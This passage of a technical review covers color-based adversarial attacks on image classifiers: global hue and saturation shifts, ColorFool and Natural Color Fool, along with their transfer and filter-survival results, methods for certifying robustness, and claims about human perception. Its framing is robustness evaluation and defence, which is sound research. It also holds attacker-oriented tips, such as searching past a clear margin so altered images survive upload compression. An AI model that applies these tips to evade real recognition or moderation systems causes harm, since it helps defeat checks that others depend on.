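For hue alone, gradient search loses its computational advantage over a grid. Ten steps from each of five starting points make 50 steps, each of which requires a gradient as well as a classification. A grid of 50 hues requires only the classifications and leaves gaps of only 7.2 degrees. Hsiung and colleagues base their general argument about computation on the claim that $K^N$ is larger than $N \cdot K^2$, where $K$ is the number of grid values per parameter and $N$ is the number of parameters. That is true for five parameters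 and any grid, but false for one or two parameters.

The five starting points may also matter. The command that Hsiung and colleagues published for the single hue attack sets ten iterations and doesn't specify any restarts.

Even with five parameters, results depend heavily on the search method. Against the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Hsiung and colleagues' five-parameter attack with an optimized order succeeded 53.6% of the time when they optimized the parameters one after another (the component-wise method), but 30.9% when they optimized them all at once. Both methods could use the same parameter ranges, so thorough searches would have given nearly the same success rate.

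Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, raised attack success further with nominally the same ranges. They let an attack apply the same type of change several times, within a narrower interval each time. The success rate against an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 45.6% to 64.6%, with only one or two gradient steps per change. Among the defended ImageNet networks they tested, the gain was largest, at about 15 to 20 percentage points, against the one trained with GAT.

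Sun and colleagues mainly credit the additional random starting values, which keep the search from getting stuck at a poor local peak. When they tested this with rotation alone, the gain was much smaller, from 8.3% with one rotation to 9.7% with three. Repeating a change can also produce images slightly outside the original range. If each of two saturation changes may use a factor up to 1.15, together they can reach 1.32. Better searching is still the most likely reason for most of the gain, because success also rose with rotations in half-width intervals, which can't add up to more than the original limit.

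### How to evaluate a network and recognize a weak search

For global HSV shifts, a grid should come first, with other searches as checks on it:

1. Count the images that the network misclassifies without an attack as errors. Test the others at every 5 degrees of hue and, if saturation may vary, at seven factors that include both ends of the range and 1.
2. For each image that survives, record the margin at every grid point, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Search again around the points with the smallest margins, at intervals of 1 degree and then 0.1.
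3. Run 1,000 random trials per surviving image over the same ranges. If they fool the network on more than a handful of images, the grid is too coarse.
4. Run gradient steps from the points with the smallest margins. The steps should be a few degrees long and get shorter, and the hue shift should wrap around the circle.
5. Count an image as robust only if every search failed, and save the successful shift for every other image so that someone else can check it.

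The margins help in judging whether the grid missed a failure. If the margin at an image's worst grid point is 4 and the margins at neighboring points differ by 0.2, a failure between them is unlikely, but it is quite possible if the worst margin is only 0.1.

A weak search often shows in its results, most clearly when accuracy keeps falling as the number of trials grows. Hosseini and Poovendran plot success against the number of trials, and every evaluation should include such a curve. If success is still rising at the last trial, the reported robust accuracy is too high. Other signs of a weak search are large differences between runs and a random search that succeeds where a gradient attack has failed.

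An attack may also have missed the worst case if allowing more kinds of perturbation appears to do less damage. On a GAT-trained ImageNet network, Hsiung and colleagues found that the L-infinity attack succeeded on 57.9% of images alone, but on only 56.5% when followed by a search over rotations. The attacker could choose a rotation of zero, so the true worst case can't have become milder. The L-infinity attack used 20 steps alone, while the composite attack used ten per component, which may be enough to explain the difference.

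### Proving that no shift works

Testing a grid of shifts, however fine, can't rule out a successful attack between the grid points. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rotation attack that fails at both 30 and 30.00009 degrees but could still succeed at some angle in between.

This holds only if pixel components can take any value. If the program rounds them to whole numbers from 0 to 255, a full turn of the color wheel produces a finite number of different images. Each component rises by at most 255 levels and falls by at most 255, so the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image change at most about 1.6 million times. Testing every resulting image would amount to a proof, but only for that picture and only for hue shifts. An ImageNet photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels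 could need 77 million tests, and varying saturation as well would multiply that number.

Semantify-NN, a method by Mohapatra and colleagues, covers the continuous range by making the recoloring part of the network. For a given picture, it adds layers in front of the classifier that take only the size of the shift as input and output the recolored picture. The combined network has one input number instead of 3,072, and the task is to prove that its label stays the same for every value of that number in an interval.

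This works because the added layers use the same operation as the rest of the network, $\max(0,z)$, which researchers call a ReLU. With hue $h$ on a scale from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees, the red component of a pixel is $m + (V-m)\,\phi_R(h)$, where $V$ and $m$ are its largest and smallest components and

$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \sigma_1(h) + \sigma_2(h) + \sigma_4(h) - \sigma_5(h), \qquad \sigma_i(h) = \max(0,\,h-i).$$

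The function $\phi_R$ is 1 up to a hue of 60 degrees, falls to 0 at 120, stays there until 240, then rises back to 1 at 300 and stays there. Green and blue have similar formulas. The brownish orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a hue of 1/3 in units of 60 degrees. Shifting its hue by 2, or 120 degrees, turns it green, with $\phi_R = 0$ and a red component of 0.2.

A verification program then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output over the interval. It bounds any nonlinear function with straight lines above and below it. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no shift in the interval can make the network misclassify the image. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose.

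Existing verification programs could handle L-infinity bounds, so one could also calculate how far each component moves under a hue shift and certify a box containing all of those changes. But the box also contains images whose pixels have changed independently, almost none of which a global shift could produce. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average hue range certified this way was only 0.4 degrees. Adding the recoloring layers raised it to 24 degrees.

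Wide intervals remain difficult to certify even with the added layers. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a single pass of this kind of program certifies a set of images, the proof also covers every blend of those images. Averaging a pixel with the same pixel after a half turn of hue always gives gray. A single proof for a half turn would therefore also have to cover a grayscale copy of the picture, which the network may misclassify even if it classifies every hue-shifted version correctly.

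The solution is to split the range into shorter intervals and certify each one separately. A few intervals were enough for color changes. These are the average ranges for 200 test images, with hue in degrees and saturation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | Hue, no splitting | Hue, with splitting | Hue, grid attack | Saturation, with splitting | Saturation, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
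| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 21° | 58° | 87° | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 24° | 108° | 118° | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 46° | 139° | 143° | 0.435 | 0.444 |

The true average limit lies between the range proved with splitting and the smallest shift at which the grid attack succeeded. For the convolutional network, these are only 10 degrees apart. Adding hue-shifted pictures to the training data of the traffic-sign network lengthened its proved range only slightly, from 139 to 144 degrees.

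Mohapatra and colleagues certified these ranges against only one randomly chosen wrong label per image. The safe range against every wrong label would be shorter, just as the 2018 search succeeded far more often when any wrong label would do. The CIFAR-10 networks were also small, with a clean accuracy of only 60 to 70%.

Semantify-NN uses HSL, a relative of HSV that replaces value with lightness, the average of a pixel's largest and smallest components. The hue results carry over exactly to HSV because a hue shift leaves both of those components unchanged in either system. The saturation results don't carry over, since removing all saturation turns the orange pixel into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in HSL but (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) in HSV. GAT's saturation change would still be easy to encode in the same way, because it turns a component $c$ into $V - k(V-c)$, which is a straight line in the factor $k$ until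 the saturation reaches 1.

### Choosing where to split

Splitting becomes slow on larger networks. If the intervals are equal, they all have to be short enough for the hardest part of the range, which wastes time on the easy parts. A common alternative, branch-and-bound, tries the whole range first and then halves any interval that fails, so it spends a lot of time on intervals that are too long. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system VeeP (*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, 2022) predicts a good length for each interval from the results of the previous ones.

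VeeP starts at the original image and extends the proved range outward. Before each step, it fits two curves to its recent results, both as functions of the interval's length $\delta$:

$$V(\delta) = \alpha_V\,\delta\,e^{-\beta_V\delta}, \qquad S(\delta) = \alpha_S + \beta_S\,e^{\gamma_S\delta}$$

Here $V$ is the speed of the proof, or the length proved per unit of time, rather than a pixel's value as before. $S$ is the lowest possible score of the correct label minus the highest possible score of any other, so the proof succeeds when $S$ is positive. VeeP chooses the length with the highest speed among those for which it predicts a positive $S$. The speed is highest at $\delta = 1/\beta_V$. If that length is too long to prove, VeeP uses the longest one predicted to succeed.

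After a failure, VeeP tries a shorter interval. If it fails even with an interval of 0.00001, it stops and assumes that an adversarial example lies just beyond the proved range. The proved range is safe even if that assumption is wrong.

With a time limit of 90 minutes for most networks, VeeP proved on average 96% of the maximal range in 29 minutes. The two older ways of splitting proved an average of 73% in 58 minutes. These percentages measure distance, not the share of images. A result of 96% means that the proof covered 96% of the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example that a grid search had found. Results for hue and saturation varied considerably:

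| Network | Shift | Nearest adversarial example | VeeP | Branch-and-bound | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Hue | 3.36 | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Saturation | 0.83 | 98% in 6 min | 100% in 21 min | 96% in 69 min |
| Small AlexNet, ImageNet | Hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| Small AlexNet, ImageNet | Saturation | 0.39 | 97% in 28 min | 79% in 69 min | 71% in 75 min |

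If VeeP uses the same hue scale as Semantify-NN, its proved hue ranges are about 200 degrees for the ResNet and 46 degrees for the AlexNet. These ranges extend in only one direction, but an attacker can shift hue in either. Both networks had also been adversarially trained with PGD, which tends to make proofs easier.

VeeP also certified larger networks, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give no hue results for them. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, VeeP certified 98% of the maximal saturation range in 45 minutes per image on eight GPUs. On ImageNet, a recoloring layer in Semantify-NN's original form would take more than 60 gigabytes of memory. Most of the layer's weights are zero, so VeeP stores only the nonzero ones.

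Neither Semantify-NN nor VeeP gives the share of test images that are safe under every allowed combination of hue and saturation, so their results can't be compared with 5.7% or 81.8%. The published proofs treat hue and saturation separately, and the results are average ranges. The proofs are also slow. At 28 minutes per image, proving the hue ranges of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the small ResNet would take one processor more than six months. For now, proofs are practical for checking a sample of the images for which a grid search finds no misclassification.

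*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses the added input layer in aviation. The layer has one extra input that adds the same amount of brightness to every pixel, which lets existing programs verify robustness to brightness changes and small noise together. The paper covers brightness and contrast but not hue.

### Randomizing the hue

A guarantee takes much less computation if the classifier can be changed. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) replace each input with a randomly shifted copy before the network classifies it. If the random hue shift is equally likely to be any angle, an attacker's hue shift has no effect, because the sum of the two shifts is also equally likely to be any angle. The certified accuracy is therefore the same for hue shifts of any size.

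In the 2018 results, a single random hue shift fooled the VGG16 on more than 14% of images, so randomly rotating every picture's hue before classification would lower its clean accuracy from 93.6% to roughly 80% at most. But no hue shift could then reduce its average accuracy further. Training the network on randomly shifted images should recover part of the loss.

For other changes, the guarantee weakens as the shifts get larger. Kumar and colleagues prove that

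$$\big|\text{accuracy before the shift} - \text{accuracy after the shift}\big| \le \psi(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average size of the shift over all images. The function $\psi$ measures how much the random copies of an image and of its shifted version can differ in distribution. With hue drawn from the whole circle they don't differ at all, so $\psi$ is zero. For saturation and brightness, $\psi$ grows with $\epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ is an average, an attacker may shift some images a lot and others not at all.

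The guarantee concerns average accuracy over many images and random draws, so it doesn't show that any particular image is safe. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly gets a new random hue each time and can keep trying until the network misclassifies it.

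## Recoloring only the regions where people accept it

A global HSV shift applies the same change to every part of a photograph, so a shift that turns a car green may also turn the driver's face green. People accept a wall or a curtain in almost any color, but they notice an odd color on skin, sky, grass or water. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) exploits this difference by recoloring most objects freely, keeping the colors of plants, water and sky within chosen limits, and leaving people unchanged. Like the 2018 color-shift attack, it searches at random and needs only the label the network returns.

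### How ColorFool recolors a picture

ColorFool first runs a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of region such as wall, tree or road. The network learned 150 region types from ADE20K, a collection of labeled scenes. ColorFool treats four groups of these types as sensitive: person, vegetation, water and sky. It recolors everything else freely.

The program then converts the picture to Lab and adds the same two numbers to the a and b coordinates of every pixel in a region. In trial $n$ of at most $N$, a pixel changes as follows:

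$$(L,\,a,\,b) \;\to\; \left(L,\;\; a+\tfrac{n}{N}\,d_a,\;\; b+\tfrac{n}{N}\,d_b\right)$$

Lightness stays the same. ColorFool draws $d_a$ and $d_b$ at random from a range that depends on the region's type and on the lowest and highest values already in the region:

| Region | Range of $d_a$ | Range of $d_b$ | Colors after a full-size shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | −128 − lowest a, to −highest a | −lowest b, to 127 − highest b | Yellow to green |
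| Water, sky | −128 − lowest a, to −highest a | −128 − lowest b, to −highest b | Green through cyan to blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

If a lawn's pixels run from −40 to −10 in a and from 10 to 40 in b, the shift in a can be anything from −128 + 40 = −88 to 10, and the shift in b anything from −10 to 127 − 40 = 87. After any of these shifts, every pixel's a is still at most 0 and its b at least 0, so the lawn stays between yellow and green.

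The factor $n/N$ keeps the early changes small. A quarter of the way through the trials, the lawn's color can shift by only −22 to 2.5 in a and −2.5 to about 22 in b. After each trial, ColorFool converts the picture back to RGB, rounds the values to whole numbers and classifies the result. It stops if the label differs from the one the network gave the original picture. Otherwise, it draws new shifts.

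The "natural" limits are wide enough to let the lawn become almost as vivid as the purest green a screen can show (a is about −86 and b about 83). Many of the shifts produce colors that a screen can't show, so clipping can still change the lightness.

The limits also depend on a region's most extreme pixels. If the lawn contains one red flower with an a value of 50, the range of $d_a$ becomes −88 to −50, and every full-size shift pushes the whole lawn far toward green. In a sunset sky with b between 10 and 50, the shift in b must lie between −138 and −50, which turns orange into blue. The new sky may be believable, but the rule has forced a large change on a region it was meant to protect. Replacing the lowest and highest values with, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles could reduce the effect of outliers like the flower.

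It is unclear whether ColorFool shifts all the free regions together or each one separately. The formula in *ColorFool* gives them one common shift, whereas the later *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020), which shares two authors with *ColorFool*, writes a separate shift for each. The difference matters a lot for indoor scenes. A picture of a dog on a sofa has no sensitive region, so under the first formula ColorFool chooses only two numbers and shifts the whole picture by them. With separate shifts, the dog, sofa, wall and floor could all change differently.

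### How often it succeeds

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro tested ColorFool on three datasets. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, three ImageNet images from each of the 1,000 classes, and 50 images from each of 60 privacy-sensitive scene types in Places365. On each dataset they attacked a ResNet-50, a ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate design. The success rate was between 91.7% and 100% for all nine pairs of dataset and classifier.

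The lowest success rate, 91.7%, is for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the global color-shift attack succeeded on 88.9% of images. Both rates are the share of all images whose predicted label changed, including those where the change corrected the classifier's mistake.

ColorFool often changed a wrong label to the right one. In their later paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues report that the ResNet-50's accuracy on the same 3,000 images fell from 72.6% to 16.0% under ColorFool and to 15.6% under the global attack. But ColorFool left only 8.3% of the labels unchanged, so at least 7.7% of the images must have gone from a wrong label to the right one. If images misclassified before the attack count as errors, the network's robust accuracy was at most 8.3% under ColorFool and 11.1% under the global attack. The network's accuracy after the two attacks looks similar only because ColorFool corrected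 more of its mistakes.

Most of the new labels are also close to the old ones. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the ImageNet labels into eleven broad groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothes. ColorFool moved ResNet-50's label to a different group on only 40.0% of images, and the global attack did so on 40.6%. Of 390 dog pictures, ColorFool changed the label to another breed on 317. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, so a successful attack on it often causes a much smaller error than mislabeling a CIFAR-10 truck as a frog.

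ColorFool's random search may also miss many images that its rules would allow an attacker to use. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, gave ColorFool 500 trials per image against an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. It succeeded on 60.2% and took 40 seconds per image. Their own attack, which follows gradients to adjust the color curves of the whole picture, succeeded on 88.7% and took 12 seconds per image. The two attacks search different sets of images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the gradients in their own attack with random draws, it became much weaker, even with ten times as many trials. Adding parameters made the random search harder still.

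For a picture with vegetation, water, sky and free regions, ColorFool chooses eight numbers, compared with two for a global shift. Trying ten values for each would mean testing 100 million pictures, so the grid search that works well for global shifts is impractical. ColorFool's published success rates come from a random search, and the worst case within its limits is probably worse for the network than those rates suggest. Taking gradient steps on the eight numbers from many starting points would be a stronger test.

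Chance has less effect on which wrong label the classifier gives. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro ran the attack 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet pictures. For most pictures, the majority of runs produced the same wrong label, although the random colors differed each time.

### Why the global attack transfers better

An attack transfers if the images made against one network also fool another that the attacker never used. Transfer matters to anyone who can't query the real target, and here the cruder attack wins. These are the results for ImageNet images made against the ResNet-50:

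| Attack | ResNet-50 (attacked) | ResNet-18 (unseen) | AlexNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool without region limits | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| Global color shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| Repeated L-infinity steps | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |

Both color attacks transfer far better than the L-infinity attack. Across the three datasets, the global attack beat ColorFool in 17 of the 18 pairings of an attacked network with an unseen one. The exception was CIFAR-10 images made against ResNet-18 and tested on ResNet-50.

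Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to where the attacks change colors. The global attack recolors everything, including regions that carry a lot of information for the classifier, while ColorFool limits its changes in some of those regions because people would notice. If that were the main reason, removing ColorFool's limits should close most of the 19.2-point gap, but it raised transfer to the ResNet-18 by only 1.4 percentage points. Perhaps few ImageNet pictures contain enough sky, water, plants or people for the limits to matter much, but then the limits can't explain the gap either.

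The size of the changes is a likelier cause. ColorFool starts with tiny shifts and stops at the first one that changes the label, so its images often lie barely past the attacked network's decision boundary, and there is little reason to expect them to fool another network. The global attack draws from the whole color wheel from the first trial and often overshoots the boundary. The correct label was among the ResNet-50's five most likely labels for 90.6% of the images before the attack, 87.2% after ColorFool and 76.0% after the global attack.

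This explanation also fits the results for AlexNet, which is the easiest of the three networks to fool, so ColorFool stops earliest on it. ColorFool images made against AlexNet fooled the ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the global attack. For images made against the ResNet-50 and tested on AlexNet, the gap between the attacks is proportionally much smaller.

Lightness could be another cause, because a hue rotation changes the pattern of light and dark and ColorFool mostly preserves it, but the evidence suggests that this effect is small. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested images made to fool an Inception-v3 on a VGG-19, a relative of the VGG16 in the 2018 experiments. In color, the VGG-19 misclassified 45.8% of the global attack's images and 31.8% of ColorFool's. In grayscale, the figures were 33.6% and 31.1%, compared with 26.7% for unaltered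 grayscale pictures. Removing color therefore cut the global attack's lead from 14 percentage points to 2.5.

The comparison in *ColorFool* may also overstate how well the global attack transfers. Shamsabadi and colleagues reimplemented that attack, and their formula draws the saturation shift from 0 to 1 at every trial, whereas the original search begins with small shifts. If the new code follows the formula, its images are more garish than the original attack's and probably transfer better as a result. Running ColorFool without region limits and with full-size shifts from the first trial, then measuring transfer again, would help to separate these causes.

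### Compression and blurring

Hosseini and Poovendran argued that natural-looking changes contain no noise for filters to remove. Two common filters are JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood.

Shamsabadi and colleagues applied such filters to images made to fool the ImageNet ResNet-50 and measured how many still changed its label. DeepFool, in the last row, is an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

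| Attack | No filter | 7 bits per component | JPEG, quality 100 | JPEG, quality 25 | Median, 2×2 | Median, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 83.1% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 54.6% | 74.0% |
| Global color shift | 89.0% | 86.6% | 73.7% | 67.6% | 65.2% | 78.3% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |

More than half of ColorFool's images still fool the classifier after each filter in the table, while most of DeepFool's stop working after any one of them. Heavy blurring causes errors by itself, which is almost certainly why ColorFool appears to do better after a 5×5 median filter than after a 2×2 one. A fair test would run the same filters on unaltered pictures and report how many labels change.

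Even the mildest filters undid some of ColorFool's successes. Storing each color component with 7 bits instead of 8 changes it by about one level out of 255, which nobody can see, but it undid about 9% of them. JPEG compression at its highest quality undid a third. The same filters undid 3% and 17% of the global attack's successes. So a good part of ColorFool's success rate comes from images so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any disturbance can push them back. An attacker who wants images that survive an upload to a website should keep searching until the wrong label scores higher by a clear margin, and accept larger color changes.

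Filters can also help detect attacks. An image is suspicious if compressing or blurring it changes the network's output a lot. Shamsabadi and colleagues set the detection threshold to flag 5% of clean training images. On the private scenes, 75% of ColorFool's images against the ResNet-50 escaped detection by all the filters, as did 73% of the global attack's images, but only 5% of those made with repeated L-infinity steps.

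Grayscale conversion is the filter best suited to countering a color attack. In Yuan and colleagues' test, it cut the error that ColorFool added to VGG-19 from about 20 percentage points to about 4. But it also raised the network's error on unaltered pictures from 11.4% to 26.7%, so a defender would have to retrain the network on grayscale images to make the filter worthwhile.

### Where the region rules go wrong

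ColorFool depends on accurate segmentation. If the segmentation network mistakes a face for part of a wall, the attack can recolor the face without limits and may turn it violet. If the network mistakes a blue wall for sky, the attack has fewer colors to choose from, but the error does no visible harm. Zhao and colleagues inspected ColorFool's images and found artifacts from imperfect segmentation. Segmentation is probably least reliable on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny compared with the scenes the network learned from. The region limits made almost no difference to transfer on CIFAR-10, where 25.4% of the images made against the ResNet-50 fooled the ResNet-18 with the limits and 25.5% did without them.

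Even correct masks can leave visible seams, because each pixel belongs to only one region and the formula does not blend the color shifts at the border. If the mask for a tree ends two pixels inside its crown, the outermost leaves get the color change meant for the house behind it, and the tree gains a colored rim. This seam is a new edge that could confuse the network by itself, so some of ColorFool's successes may come from such edges rather than from the colors. Softening the masks by a few pixels and rerunning the attack on the images where it succeeded would show how many of those successes depend on the seams.

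A bigger problem is that ColorFool's list of sensitive regions protects the background but omits most of the objects that ImageNet's labels name, such as strawberries, fire trucks and golden retrievers. The attack can recolor these objects freely. Zhao and colleagues found that it usually gives unrealistic colors to objects outside the four protected groups, and people in their user study preferred the images from all three rival attacks.

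An unrestricted color change may alter the correct label for some classes, as it may for some medical images. ImageNet has separate labels for lemons and oranges, for red foxes and gray foxes, and for the green Granny Smith apple. If ColorFool turns a Granny Smith red, the network is arguably correct to stop labeling it as one.

Robots that pick out objects by color face the same difficulty. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a way to train robot-control models to keep working when someone shines a colored spotlight on the scene. The method varies saturation, value, contrast and sharpness widely but leaves hue unchanged. On a task where color identifies the right object, a model trained this way succeeded 88.8% of the time under attack, and in ordinary light it never grasped an object of the wrong color. An attack for such tasks would need a fifth protected group, containing every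 object whose color determines the answer.

One could extend ColorFool's list by hand, with narrow color ranges for fruit, road signs and animals. But every new entry depends on someone's judgment of what looks natural, and the segmentation network must be able to recognize the category. An easier precaution is to report attack success separately for classes defined by their color and for classes such as cars and chairs, which come in any color.

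### Neither attack covers the other

A network that withstands ColorFool does not necessarily withstand global HSV shifts, because ColorFool can't produce every globally shifted picture. It never changes a person or makes the sky red. Even in a picture made up entirely of free regions, its Lab shift moves all colors in the same direction, while a hue rotation turns them around the gray axis. For example, rotating the hue of a red car with a gray bumper by 120 degrees makes the car green and leaves the bumper gray. A single Lab shift that turned the car green would also tint the bumper.

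The global shifts that GAT allows can't reproduce ColorFool's changes either. They leave gray pixels gray, whereas ColorFool can turn a gray wall blue. They also can't recolor a wall without recoloring a person's skin.

Robust accuracy under one attack therefore does not bound robust accuracy under the other. ColorFool is a useful test for a network trained on worst-case HSV shifts because the network can't do well merely by having trained on the same images. If its robust accuracy against ColorFool rises, the network has gained some robustness beyond HSV shifts, though only to another kind of color change.

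An evaluator can make a strictly harder test than the global shift by letting each region have its own hue and saturation change in HSV, while still allowing all regions to change equally. The larger set of changes then includes every global shift.

### Natural colors from a library

Yuan and colleagues' attack, Natural Color Fool, replaces ColorFool's hand-made ranges with colors from real photographs. For each of the 150 region types in ADE20K, a library holds 20 color distributions, each taken from an actual object of that type. The attack segments the picture, draws one distribution for each type of region in it, and mixes them in proportion to the area each region covers. This gives a target for the overall colors of the picture. The attack then computes a 3×3 matrix $T$ that maps the picture's colors $x$ in Lab to

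$$x' = T(x-\mu_x) + \mu_H,$$

where $\mu_x$ is the picture's average color and $\mu_H$ is the target's. The matrix makes the spread of the new colors, and the way the three coordinates vary together, match the target. The attack tries 50 random targets and keeps the one that raises the loss most on a network the attacker has. It then adjusts $T$ with 15 gradient steps that may change no entry by more than 0.2, repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

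The method uses the regions only to choose the target and applies the same transformation to every pixel. This creates no seams, but it doesn't guarantee that grass gets a color from the grass entries, and it recolors people along with everything else. Unlike ColorFool, the method can change lightness.

Natural Color Fool transfers much better than either older attack. When Yuan and colleagues made images to fool a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 misclassified 72.1% of them, compared with 46.9% for the global attack and 27.8% for ColorFool. These rates include the 11.4% of pictures that the VGG-19 misclassified without any attack. The choice of segmentation network changed the 72.1% rate by only about four percentage points.

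Most of the attack's strength comes from searching for damaging colors. When natural colors were drawn at random, without using the loss, an Inception-v3 misclassified 27.3% of the images, compared with 19.2% of the originals. Picking the most damaging target colors without restarts or gradient steps raised this to 51.6%, and the full method reached 83.8%. Ordinary variation in a scene's colors therefore does rather little harm, even though many recolorings within the same range fool the network. Rerunning the attack requires the color library and the segmentation masks, and the code repository for *Natural Color Fool* gives instructions for both.

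### Newer attacks

Since 2025, work on attacks without pixel bounds seems to have moved from recoloring toward diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *TRAIL* (2025) and *IDATA* (2026) both use them to make images that transfer to unseen networks. *TRAIL* justifies the move by saying that earlier unbounded attacks, including hue and saturation shifts, perform poorly on networks the attacker can't inspect. However, the global shift fooled an unseen AlexNet more than three times out of four. Researchers still use the older attacks for comparison. *SCOOTER* (2025), for example, reran several of them to collect human judgments of the images.

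A diffusion model can change texture and shape as well as color. This gives the attacker more options, but it makes color robustness harder to judge, since a failure may come from a change in texture or shape. ColorFool and Natural Color Fool are still better tests of color robustness.

*Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026), the recent work closest to ColorFool's region limits, attacks automatic colorization programs instead of classifiers. It alters pictures so that these programs give them colors that don't suit their content. Like ColorFool, it uses knowledge of which colors are natural for which objects, but to make the result look wrong. On one colorizer, the paper's measure of how far the output departs from natural colors rose from 1.26 to 3.05, and was still 2.68 after JPEG compression. Someone attacking classifiers could also use such a measure to discard recolored pictures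 that score too high, instead of relying on ColorFool's four hand-picked regions.

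## Checking what people see

Papers on color attacks tend to run together three claims about people: that they still give the altered picture its original label, that the picture looks natural, and that they don't notice the alteration. A picture looks natural if someone who sees only that picture would take it for an ordinary, unedited photograph. An alteration goes unnoticed if someone who also sees the original can't tell the two apart. One picture can pass some of these tests and fail others:

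| Change | Keeps its label | Looks natural | Goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue of a red car shifted by 1 degree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red car turned blue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brown dog turned green | Yes | No | No |
| Ripe banana turned green, where the labels are "ripe" and "unripe" | No | Yes | No |

### Which claim an attack needs

Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get it past a program that recognizes copyrighted video. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* gives this as a case where the attacker only has to preserve the content. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate obvious changes, so they would still watch a match in the wrong colors.

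A natural look matters when someone watching might object. In another scenario from the same paper, people banned from a building try to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. The guards don't know the banned faces, so a disguise can differ greatly from the person's own face as long as it looks like a real face and isn't, for example, green.

None of the paper's scenarios requires an alteration to go unnoticed, but a less noticeable change can still help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or keep using it for longer.

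Adversarial training depends only on the first claim, that the label stays correct. A picture of a green dog labeled "dog" is a correct training example, however odd it looks. Too many odd pictures may waste some of the network's capacity, but wrong labels train it to make mistakes.

### What the early papers measured

Hosseini and Poovendran require only that people see the same object, but they also call their images natural-looking and describe the perturbation as not visible. They support these claims with sample images and ran no test with people. The objects in the samples are recognizable, but many of the colors are plainly different, so the samples support the claim that people see the same object but not the claim that the change is invisible.

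Other experiments give indirect evidence that people can still name recolored objects. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), removing color lowered people's accuracy by 1.88% and that of three networks by 4.81%. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) laid a primary color over the pictures, which is closer to an attack. The median accuracy of 63 people fell from 85.7% to 81.0%, and that of three networks from 76.2% to 38.1%. The drop for people was statistically significant. The larger drop for the networks was not, because there were only three of them and their results differed a lot. Neither experiment rotated hues, which gives different objects different wrong colors.

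For ColorFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues define "unnoticeable" to mean that people perceive the same shapes and layout and that the colors look natural. Under this definition, a red car turned blue is unnoticeable. They also ran no test with people, and used NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. It learned from a collection of photographs that people had scored for their aesthetic quality. These are the average scores for attacks on the ResNet-50, where higher is better:

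| Images | Private scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| Global color shift | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool without region limits | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |
| DeepFool | 4.95 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

The NIMA scores are poor evidence of naturalness. On two of the three datasets, globally shifted images scored higher than the untouched photographs, so NIMA may give higher scores to stronger colors. Removing ColorFool's region limits, which are meant to keep the colors believable, didn't lower the scores.

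Images with global shifts scored lower than the clean images only on ImageNet, where the difference was 0.43. DeepFool's images lost 0.30, even though its changes are usually hard to see. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that ColorFool keeps each picture at its native resolution. If the other attacks worked on resized pictures, the resizing could account for much of both drops.

### Asking people directly

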